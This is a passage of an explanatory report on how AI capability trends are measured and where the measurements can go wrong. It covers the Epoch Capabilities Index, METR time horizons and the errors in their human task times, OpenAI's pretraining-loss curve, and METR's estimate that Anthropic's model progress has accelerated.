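An analyst should take the whole series from a single fit and record the date of that fit, because adding the newest value to a series saved a year earlier mixes two scales. Conversions between the index and other measures can also go out of date. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, but later refits and new models may have changed that relationship.

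### Tests of the forecasts and the early warning

To test forecasts made with the index, Ho and colleagues fitted a trend to data up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The forecast was slightly too low. All the models that advanced the frontier after the cutoff were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers deliberately chose a cutoff just before these models appeared, which made the test hard. But one forecast over one year is too little to show how large the errors usually are.

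They also compared capability with the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Under their formula for the relationship, growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to time horizons doubling every 4.1 months. The 95% interval for growth gives doubling times from 3.4 to 5.0 months, not counting any error in the formula.

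The researchers also tested how soon the index would reveal a sudden acceleration. They simulated models whose capability began to grow two, four or eight times as fast at a known date. They then fitted a line with one bend and counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the bend was large enough compared with the slope before it. With moderate noise, they detected a doubled growth rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half that level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

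The method also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the growth rate has doubled, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 40%, even if the method never missed a real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

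In the real data, the method found a bend in spring 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of the two rates, 1.95, was just below the threshold of 2. Including the sparse data from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7 and the overall growth rate to 0.42 units a year.

The simulations generated scores from the same S-shaped curve that the index uses to interpret them, so they show how the method performs when its assumptions are correct. Most objections to the index are about those assumptions.

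### Few models and sparse data

Item response theory was developed for human exams, which many people take. AI benchmarks usually test far fewer models with many more questions, and the models' abilities may be clustered instead of spread along a bell curve. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that classical estimation tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Tools that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable model rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

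Other studies have found more stable results. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated question difficulties from 12 models and found that the estimates stayed stable when any one model was left out. This shows that no single model determined the result, but it doesn't rule out a problem with clustering, since the remaining 11 models would still be clustered. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 open-weight models and all 14,042 MMLU questions, which is far more results than most benchmarks have, and concluded that the choice of models added little error.

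The ECI avoids part of this problem because it estimates a difficulty for each benchmark instead of each question. Its more serious weakness is the shortage of overlapping scores. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the index with four skills instead of one and added groups of people as test-takers. Only 6% of the cells in its table contained scores, and repeated runs gave different answers until the researchers added assumptions. One assumption was that each release in a model family probably improves on the previous one, with larger improvements after longer gaps. This is risky in a study of trends because it assumes some of the progress the analyst wants to measure.

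Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs reached a different solution, which moved the forecast dates for matching human groups by a few months to several years. However, the four-skill version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. Ho and colleagues had also found differences that one number cannot capture. Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. If an index adds many coding benchmarks, models good at coding will rise on it even if their other skills stay the same.

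The overall trend may be less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks than individual values. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index built from a different set of benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the correlation was 0.95. In a matched sample, the leading models improved by 1.16 standard deviations a year on the ECI and 1.24 on the other index, a difference of 7%. But both indexes use item-response methods, so they could agree even if those methods were faulty.

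### Scores near 0% and 100%

A benchmark measures capability precisely only while scores are in the middle of its range. An error of e in a score p causes an error in capability of about

e/(α × p × (1 − p))

The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same error in the score causes an error in capability about 5.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%. Random error in the score usually shrinks near the ends of the scale, which partly offsets this. If the random error comes only from the limited number of questions, the uncertainty in capability at 95% is 2.3 times what it is at 50%.

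The error caused by undetected faults in a benchmark does not shrink in this way. Suppose faulty questions cap the score at 90%, and a model answers 99% of the sound questions correctly. It will score about 89%, which gives log-odds of 2.1 instead of the 4.6 that 99% would give. If the index relied on that benchmark, it would show less than half of the model's lead over the benchmark's difficulty.

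Epoch AI deals with saturation by adding harder benchmarks and giving more weight to the most informative ones. The newest part of the trend then depends on benchmarks that few models have done well on. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, because most scores are in the flat part of the curve near zero. This could make the first models that do well look too capable, until more results allow a better estimate.

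### Whether the scale has equal units

The most fundamental objection is that the index may rank models correctly without measuring how far apart they are. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the assumed curve, rather than the data, determines the size of a unit.

In the three-model example, the estimate of progress depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If C had scored 97% on the new test instead of 50%, the S-shaped curve would put progress in the second year at 2.7 times that in the first, and a straight line between 0% and 100% would put it at 2.2 times. Ho and colleagues found that both shapes fitted real scores almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

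Lewis considers this choice a minor problem because it would not change the broad picture. A larger problem is the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores provide only a ranking, and the index can't be used to distinguish faster improvement in models from changes in the benchmarks.

Reasoning models appeared at roughly the same time as many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large values that Epoch AI uses in fitting. If the newer benchmarks favour the skills that reasoning models are best at, some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the change in tests.

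The acceleration METR found in the same year may not be independent confirmation. Its original task set combined very short software actions with the longer tasks in HCAST. Lewis argues that the longer tasks separate models more sharply, because a model has to get many steps right in a row. Steady progress would then seem to speed up once models had mastered the short tasks, and Lewis finds a bend in the trend at about that point.

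Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may separate models better, and the index could have correctly accounted for their steeper slopes. Lewis also compares AI measurement to early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand unevenly, so thermometers made with them disagreed, but scientists eventually developed a proper temperature scale by improving theory and instruments together.

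Time horizons have a natural unit, but an analyst still has to choose between a linear and a logarithmic scale. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. On a linear scale, that increase is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. It is only 1.3 doublings on a logarithmic scale, which is an ordinary step in a long series.

A forecaster can partly avoid the problem by predicting benchmark scores, which can be observed directly. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. If a forecaster predicts that some model will reach 80% on a named benchmark by a certain date, others can check the prediction without having to interpret the index. Forecasters can also compare scales by how well straight-line extrapolations on each one predicted later results.

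A claim that progress has become twice as fast is harder to defend, because it depends on the distances between scores on the scale. An analyst could check it by running models from before and after spring 2024 on the same old and new benchmarks, then seeing whether the acceleration appears in both sets. If it appears only in the newer benchmarks, the analyst should not build it into a forecast of general capability.

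## Allowing for errors in the human task times

METR defines the time horizon by how long tasks take people, which gives it a natural unit that a composite index lacks. But those task lengths are measurements that can contain errors, and METR fits its success curve as if each one were exact.

### How METR gets the times

According to Nguyen and Fithian, people typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two successful attempts took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the arithmetic mean is 2.5. If nobody attempted the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help. Cotra points out that long tasks more often have estimated lengths. In January 2026, METR revised the human times of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept from its earlier set.

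In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR describes several judgement calls behind the human task times. Using arithmetic means would have made the average times about 25% longer. Timing top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have made every horizon shorter, because they would have been faster than the people METR timed. Kwa thinks different conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, but that applying one convention consistently mattered most. This is right for trends, because a consistent convention mostly just shifts every horizon by roughly the same factor.

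Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in two and three hours, and the other two give up after six. The geometric mean of the successes is 2.4 hours. But the people who gave up would have needed more than six hours, so the mean for all four would be more than 3.8 hours. Survival analysis uses such failures as evidence that a task takes longer than the time spent on it. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%.

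METR excluded failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. That is a good reason to exclude someone who misread the instructions and submitted a wrong answer after an hour, but not someone who ran out of time. The true correction is therefore probably smaller than 28–47%, though above zero.

Human failures would change the slope of the trend if they were more common on long tasks, which seems likely, but the effect looks small. If accounting for them raised the oldest models' horizons by 28% and the newest models' by 47%, it would add 0.2 doublings to the roughly 6.5 between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time would be about 3% shorter.

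### How large the errors are

In March 2026, METR measured the random error in its task lengths. For tasks that several people had completed, it used the geometric mean of their times as a proxy for the true length, and about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of that mean. For tasks with both successful attempts and an earlier estimate, about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the time people took.

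METR models both kinds of error as normally distributed in the natural logarithm of the time. The standard deviation is 0.78 for one attempt, 0.78/√n for the mean of n successful attempts, and 1.05 for an estimate. With four successes, 80% of task lengths should be within a factor of about 1.65 of their true values. An estimate provides a little more than half as much information as one successful attempt, because its variance is 1.8 times as large.

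These errors bias the horizons even though they are as likely to make a task look too long as too short. Suppose researchers estimate the lengths of 40 tasks that really take four hours and six that take sixteen. About 10% of the estimates will be more than four times the true length, so about four of the four-hour tasks will appear to take at least sixteen hours. About half of the sixteen-hour tasks, or three, will also have estimates that long. A model that can do every four-hour task and no sixteen-hour task would pass four of the seven tasks estimated to take at least sixteen hours.

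The same errors make the fitted curve relating success to task length too shallow, because they mix some short tasks in with the long ones and vice versa. This tends to make the 50% horizon too long for the strongest models, and it makes the 80% horizon too short for models in general.

### Extrapolating to exact times

METR can't remove the errors from its data, but it can add more and measure the effect. This is the idea behind SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR applied it in four steps:

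1. Multiply each task's length by a random factor. The variance of the added error is λ times the variance already there, so at λ = 1 the total error variance is twice the original.
2. Refit the time horizon to the altered data. METR did this for 200 altered datasets at each level of λ.
3. Fit the formula exp(k × λ) to the ratio between the new horizon and the original one. The number k describes how quickly the horizon grows as errors are added.
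4. Set λ to −1, which stands for taking away all the error that was there at the start. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by exp(−k).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by then, the horizon fell 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies a k of about 0.45, so adding as much error as the data already contained typically lengthened the horizon by 56%.

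METR repeated the correction with other success curves, and with only the tasks it has kept private:

| Success curve | Corrected horizon, all tasks | Change | Corrected horizon, private tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 5 h 20 min | −26% |
| Standard curve with success limited to 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 5 h 9 min | −26% |
| One steepness shared by all models | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 5 h 36 min | −3% |
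| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 5 h 13 min | −30% |

Overall, METR judges that correcting for the errors could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% under its standard curve, but it warns against relying on these numbers. Setting λ to −1 extends a fitted line into a region where there can be no data, the size of the existing error is itself an estimate, and the simulated results varied widely. When METR added about as much error as it thinks the data already contain, the middle 95% of results ran from no change to a 150% increase. If removing the existing error had the reverse effect, the horizon would fall by 0% to 60%, which is the range METR says it cannot rule out.

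The row for a shared steepness hardly changes. METR normally estimates a separate steepness for each model, so errors in a few long tasks can flatten the curve of the one model that depends on them. A shared steepness prevents this because it is also fitted to the other models' results. With it, Opus 4.6's horizon was about 8.4 hours even before any correction. The shared steepness also predicted results on left-out groups of tasks better than any other curve METR tried. An analyst who needs one number for Opus 4.6 therefore has good reason to use about eight hours instead of twelve, although both are well inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

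### Why the newest horizons are the most fragile

As a cruder check, METR also treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. It chose eight hours because it had good reason to think several tasks are at least that long. Recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%, and older models' by less. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks can't fully explain their results. However, the cap doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task listed at six hours.

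The choice of tasks made a bigger difference. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out moved most models' horizons up or down by 5–10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing five machine-learning research tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5's success rates were between 0% and 50%, and Opus 4.6's were between 86% and 100%.

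The public tasks could have been in Opus 4.6's training data, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them. METR also found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks, and the model is unusually good at similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can change a time horizon substantially.

More runs of the same tasks would not help much with that. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, the model either passed every run or failed every run. If the runs had been independent, as the standard curve assumes, the figure would have been about 60%. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than one run of each of eight tasks.

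The mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 also affected horizons by changing the steepness of the curves. The fitting procedure penalised steep curves, a common technique called regularisation, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. As a result, strong models' horizons were too high and weak models' horizons were too low.

Even the easiest tasks can have this effect. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people a few minutes. The standard curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing such tasks, so these failures make the fit shallower. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

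A paradox like this appears only near saturation. When a model's horizon is in the middle of the range of tasks, many tasks on both sides of it fix the point where success falls to 50%, so changing the steepness rotates the curve around that point. For the strongest model, most tasks are shorter than the horizon and few are longer. Cotra counted 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours.

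The 50% horizon is therefore largely an extrapolation from the fitted curve. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. If the data fixed that point exactly, the 50% horizon would be 11.8 hours with a steepness of 0.6 and 8.5 hours with a steepness of 0.7.

An analyst shouldn't multiply the corrections together, because the shared steepness, the SIMEX correction and the repair of the regularisation mistake all deal partly with the same excess shallowness in the fitted curves. After METR applied SIMEX, horizons from different curves that had been several hours apart came within about an hour of each other.

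The corrections lower the newest horizons most, so they act as drift. SIMEX made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. The corrections matter more when the record is short. Suppose a trend has eight equally spaced points over three and a half years and a doubling time of 131 days. Lowering only the last point by 36% lengthens the doubling time to 136 days. With four equally spaced points over nine months and a doubling time of 89 days, the same correction lengthens it to 110 days.

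### The doubling time under different assumptions

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the doubling time. It allowed for failed attempts, for tasks that few people had completed, and for rough estimates where nobody had succeeded. The confidence intervals of the horizons widened by only 14%, probably because the small number of tasks already makes them wide. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

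The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human task times had a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people. This would happen if, for example, everyone METR timed was slower than the intended reference person by that factor. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every 131 days, a forecast date would move by about five months.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people did the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. Strong models' horizons depend on the long tasks, so they would also be too short, and the measured trend would be too flat. Suppose the people on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those on the shortest, and that this halved Opus 4.5's measured horizon but left GPT-4's unchanged. True growth between the two models would then be 7.5 doublings instead of the measured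 6.5, and the true doubling time would be 114 days instead of 131.

Records of who attempted which task would settle this. If enough people worked on both easy and hard tasks, an analyst could estimate each person's speed separately from each task's length. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to do this.

Kwa defends the long-run trend on the grounds that METR's original tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the error in the human times drifted by a factor of two between the shortest and longest tasks, a slope fitted across the whole range would change by only about 8%. By the same reasoning, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

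Errors in the task times matter more over a short period, as Kwa acknowledges. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that the times for most of the longer tasks are estimates, so a systematic error in them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 3.7 months. If the estimates overstated Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of two but didn't affect Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the true doubling time would be 6.4 months. That is close to the long-run rate, so the acceleration would disappear.

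Cunningham's worry, overestimated times for long tasks, would make the trend too steep, while the untested bias, unusually skilled people attempting the long tasks, would make it too flat. Both could be present, and they would not necessarily cancel out. More timed attempts on the long tasks, by people who have also attempted shorter ones, would reduce both problems.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had already encountered an error that varied with task difficulty on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark gave a doubling time of around 70 days instead of 104, which they attributed to annotators underestimating how long the easiest problems take.

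A shrinking underestimate could explain the whole difference only if it shrank by a factor of about 3.3 over one year of new models. That is a large change, but not an absurd one for guesses about problems that range from trivial to difficult. Contamination may account for part of the difference.

In *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, Nathan Witkin criticised the use of METR's chart to predict the replacement of knowledge workers. In a later reply there, he argued that similar trends on other benchmarks don't make METR's result more robust. His reasons were that many of the human times in those benchmarks are annotators' guesses, the tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of these benchmarks.

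Witkin is right that these errors are correlated, but the objection is stronger for some errors than for others. Annotators' guesses would make the doubling times agree falsely only if annotators on most of the benchmarks misjudged easy tasks differently from hard ones, as they seem to have done on SWE-bench Verified. Training aimed at the benchmarks is the more serious problem, because it can make all the trends steeper even if the human times are accurate.

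### Where longer tasks are not harder

Even if the human times were perfectly accurate, we still wouldn't know how well they measure difficulty for an AI system. METR's standard curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a monotone spline, a flexible curve that can bend or level off but never fall. They used the same spline for all 26 AI systems in their data, so it shows how human time relates to difficulty for AI in general.

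The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so multiplying the time horizon by a given factor does not always correspond to the same change in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the spline against the straight line by repeatedly fitting each to about four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. They used one steepness for all systems in both cases. Both versions of the spline model had better average scores than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which were mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these systems' new horizons were outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the spline gave nearly the same curves.

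Nguyen and Fithian treated METR's human times as accurate. Random errors in the times would also make difficulty seem to rise less steeply, but they would flatten one stretch only if they were larger there. METR found no clear sign that people's times varied more in that stretch, so its flatness more likely reflects the tasks themselves.

The finding undermines the trend less than one might expect. The spline model also estimates each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, and the rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than the new horizons did. The straight line is fitted to each system's results on tasks of every length, so it largely averages out the flat stretch.

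So METR's points can be a good record of relative ability even where their values in minutes are wrong. The rescaling stretches and shifts the abilities but can't make a curved trend straight, so the match supports the shape of METR's trend. The match doesn't confirm the doubling time, because the amount of stretching was chosen to fit METR's time horizons.

The same problem could return as evaluators add longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's tasks covered. If it levelled off again between, say, 50 and 500 hours, a small improvement in the models would raise horizons tenfold. If it rose more steeply, steady improvement would look like a slowdown. Fitting only the standard curve would not reveal either change, so an analyst should plot each new task's difficulty against its human time before extending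 the trend.

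## Using figures that only the developer can produce

Anyone with enough money and skilled people could retime METR's tasks, but they couldn't check some of the most informative data on AI progress, because only the developer has the models, the test data or the internal records. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. Both seemed to show that progress had sped up.

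### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this average is also called log-perplexity, and that it measures prediction rather than success at tasks. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

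Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using loss as a common measure. Pachocki contends that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and proposes that developers set limits based partly on loss and not cross a limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

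### The break in OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows METR's fit to these data, a line with one bend. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

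Those figures make the ratio look much more certain than it is. A bent line has four adjustable quantities (a level, two slopes and a date), and METR had only about a dozen data points. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

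The slow early slope also averages over an uneven decline. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by 0.07 to 0.09 in the three to four years before the break. But GPT-4 was already 0.08 below GPT-3.5 in March 2023. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. An analyst who started the series at GPT-4 would find an early slope close to zero and a ratio far above seven. The change in slope, about 0.13 a year, is safer to use than the ratio.

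GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, doesn't fit this flat stretch. It had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 from April 2026. If the analyst plotted only the best loss so far, the line would fall earlier, stay level for 14 months and then fall again, so the break would come later than February.

A change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, could also have flattened the early part. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss rises from 0.91 to 1.01. That rise would hide more progress than OpenAI made between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But GPT-4o came out 21 months before the break, so the new tokenizer can't explain why loss fell so fast in 2026.

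A change in training data could explain part of that fall. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact, since the test text is code and recent models train more heavily on code. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared their own models on benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed dataset, because the models had different training data. In their small-scale experiments, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in computing efficiency between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. If most progress in pretraining comes from data, then most of the fall in a loss curve could reflect either better models or training data that more closely resembles the test text.

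Some evidence from open-weight models goes against Ord's explanation. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the loss of 19 models on code, web text and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures were strongly correlated, and the choice between them hardly changed the results. But these models' developers did not train them on OpenAI's codebase, whereas OpenAI may have trained newer models on code that closely resembles its held-out set, even if it excluded the set itself.

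### Delayed or faster progress

The break could be real without reflecting a lasting increase in the rate of progress. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI applied those two years of research together and then used computing power it had previously been unable to exploit. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for one very large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months.

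gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. The explanation fits the flat stretch before 2026 well, because delay would make progress look too slow first and too fast afterwards.

The forecast depends heavily on which of these explanations is right. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from autumn 2026, loss fell by 0.15 in the three and a half years after GPT-4, an average of 0.043 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about 17 months later. At METR's rate since February, it would take about five months, and at the rate before February, almost three years.

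Raschka would like OpenAI to plot loss against training compute, which would help explain why its recent models are better. If they lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI just trained them with more compute. If they lie below it, OpenAI has also found better methods or data. Even then, an analyst would need to know when OpenAI developed those improvements to tell whether it is making discoveries faster or using a backlog of earlier ones.

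Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers another test. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This suggests that OpenAI's break is partly a recovery from its own delay, but not that all of the acceleration is.

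The companies used different datasets, so an analyst can't subtract one curve from the other or use their levels to judge which company is ahead. The slopes are not in comparable units either, because some text is easier to predict than other text. The most useful comparison is whether and when each curve bends.

### Why loss and the capability indices disagree

If pretraining suddenly improved, benchmark results should improve faster too. According to Techkoll, METR finds no such acceleration in the ECI or in its own composite index, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

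Epoch AI's published values show how much the index and loss disagree. The scores of OpenAI's standard models rose from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 153.3 for GPT-5.2 a year later, or 10.8 points a year. They then rose to 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or 13.5 points a year. The rate of improvement therefore increased by a factor of 1.25 on the index, compared with about seven for loss. The second period is short, so the 95% range for its rate is wide, from about 7 to 20 points a year. The rate on the index could therefore have roughly doubled, but a sevenfold increase is well outside the range.

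Loss doesn't capture much of what makes models capable. GPT-5.2 had a loss close to GPT-4's but scored 27 points higher on the ECI, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4.5 with about the same loss. Kaplan explains that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved results on the ECI and other measures but left loss almost unchanged. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

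On 5 December, METR proposed an explanation for the disagreement in a research note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. Models differ in how well they predict text, and may also differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, as reasoning models do. Both the ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so improving in either respect can raise a model's score. METR suggests that the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

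This can be written as a simple sum:

growth of the index = k × (fall in loss per year) + r

where k is the number of index points gained per unit of loss, and r is the growth from better use of output tokens. If r stayed the same in 2026, the change from 10.8 to 13.5 points a year would have to come entirely from the extra fall in loss of 0.134 a year. That makes k about 20, so the whole improvement from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would be worth only three points. If loss matters more than that, r must have shrunk just as pretraining sped up.

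Ivanov's results suggest that loss does matter more. Among 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, a model's loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the ECI. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), or 52% of the 13.3-point annual growth of the best open-weight reasoning models. The rest presumably came with better pretraining. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to closed models, but if it roughly does, METR's hypothesis requires the gains from output tokens to have slowed at just the right time. OpenAI could have caused this slowdown by moving researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining.

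Outsiders can test the hypothesis without seeing any base model. They could run OpenAI's models from 2024 to 2026 on the same benchmarks twice, once with a tight limit on output tokens and once with a generous one. If METR is right, scores under the tight limit should rise faster from early 2026. The benefit of the generous limit should have grown quickly in 2024 and 2025 and more slowly since. If scores under the tight limit don't speed up either, the drop in loss probably has more to do with OpenAI's code than with general ability. The test would be imperfect because reinforcement learning also affects short answers.

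The existing benchmark WeirdML V2 comes close to such a test, giving models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI found that a single straight line fitted the benchmark's results best, without the acceleration that other measures showed when reasoning models arrived. A bend in the WeirdML V2 trend in 2026 would support METR's hypothesis, although the benchmark limits attempts and tools rather than tokens.

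### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

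METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement behind this estimate is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

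That interval covers only one way of analysing the data. Across METR's alternatives, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which implies almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons: the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the index scored the earlier models too low but not the later ones, part of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error.

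Epoch AI's public values provide a rough check. A line through Anthropic's successive best models, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, rises by about 13 points a year. A line from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 rises by about 19 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. With six models on the later line, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 1.9. Like METR's assessment, the public data indicate that progress probably sped up, but by a smaller amount. They stop several months before METR's assessment ended and include none of Anthropic's unreleased models.

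The shape of the acceleration is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's AECI graph with different trend lines. One version had a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. In another, the slope didn't change until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, when it became 1.69 times as steep. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, but a jump combined with a smaller increase in slope fits the points well. If there was a jump, a line without one counts part of it as extra slope, and a forecast based on that line adds that part again every year.

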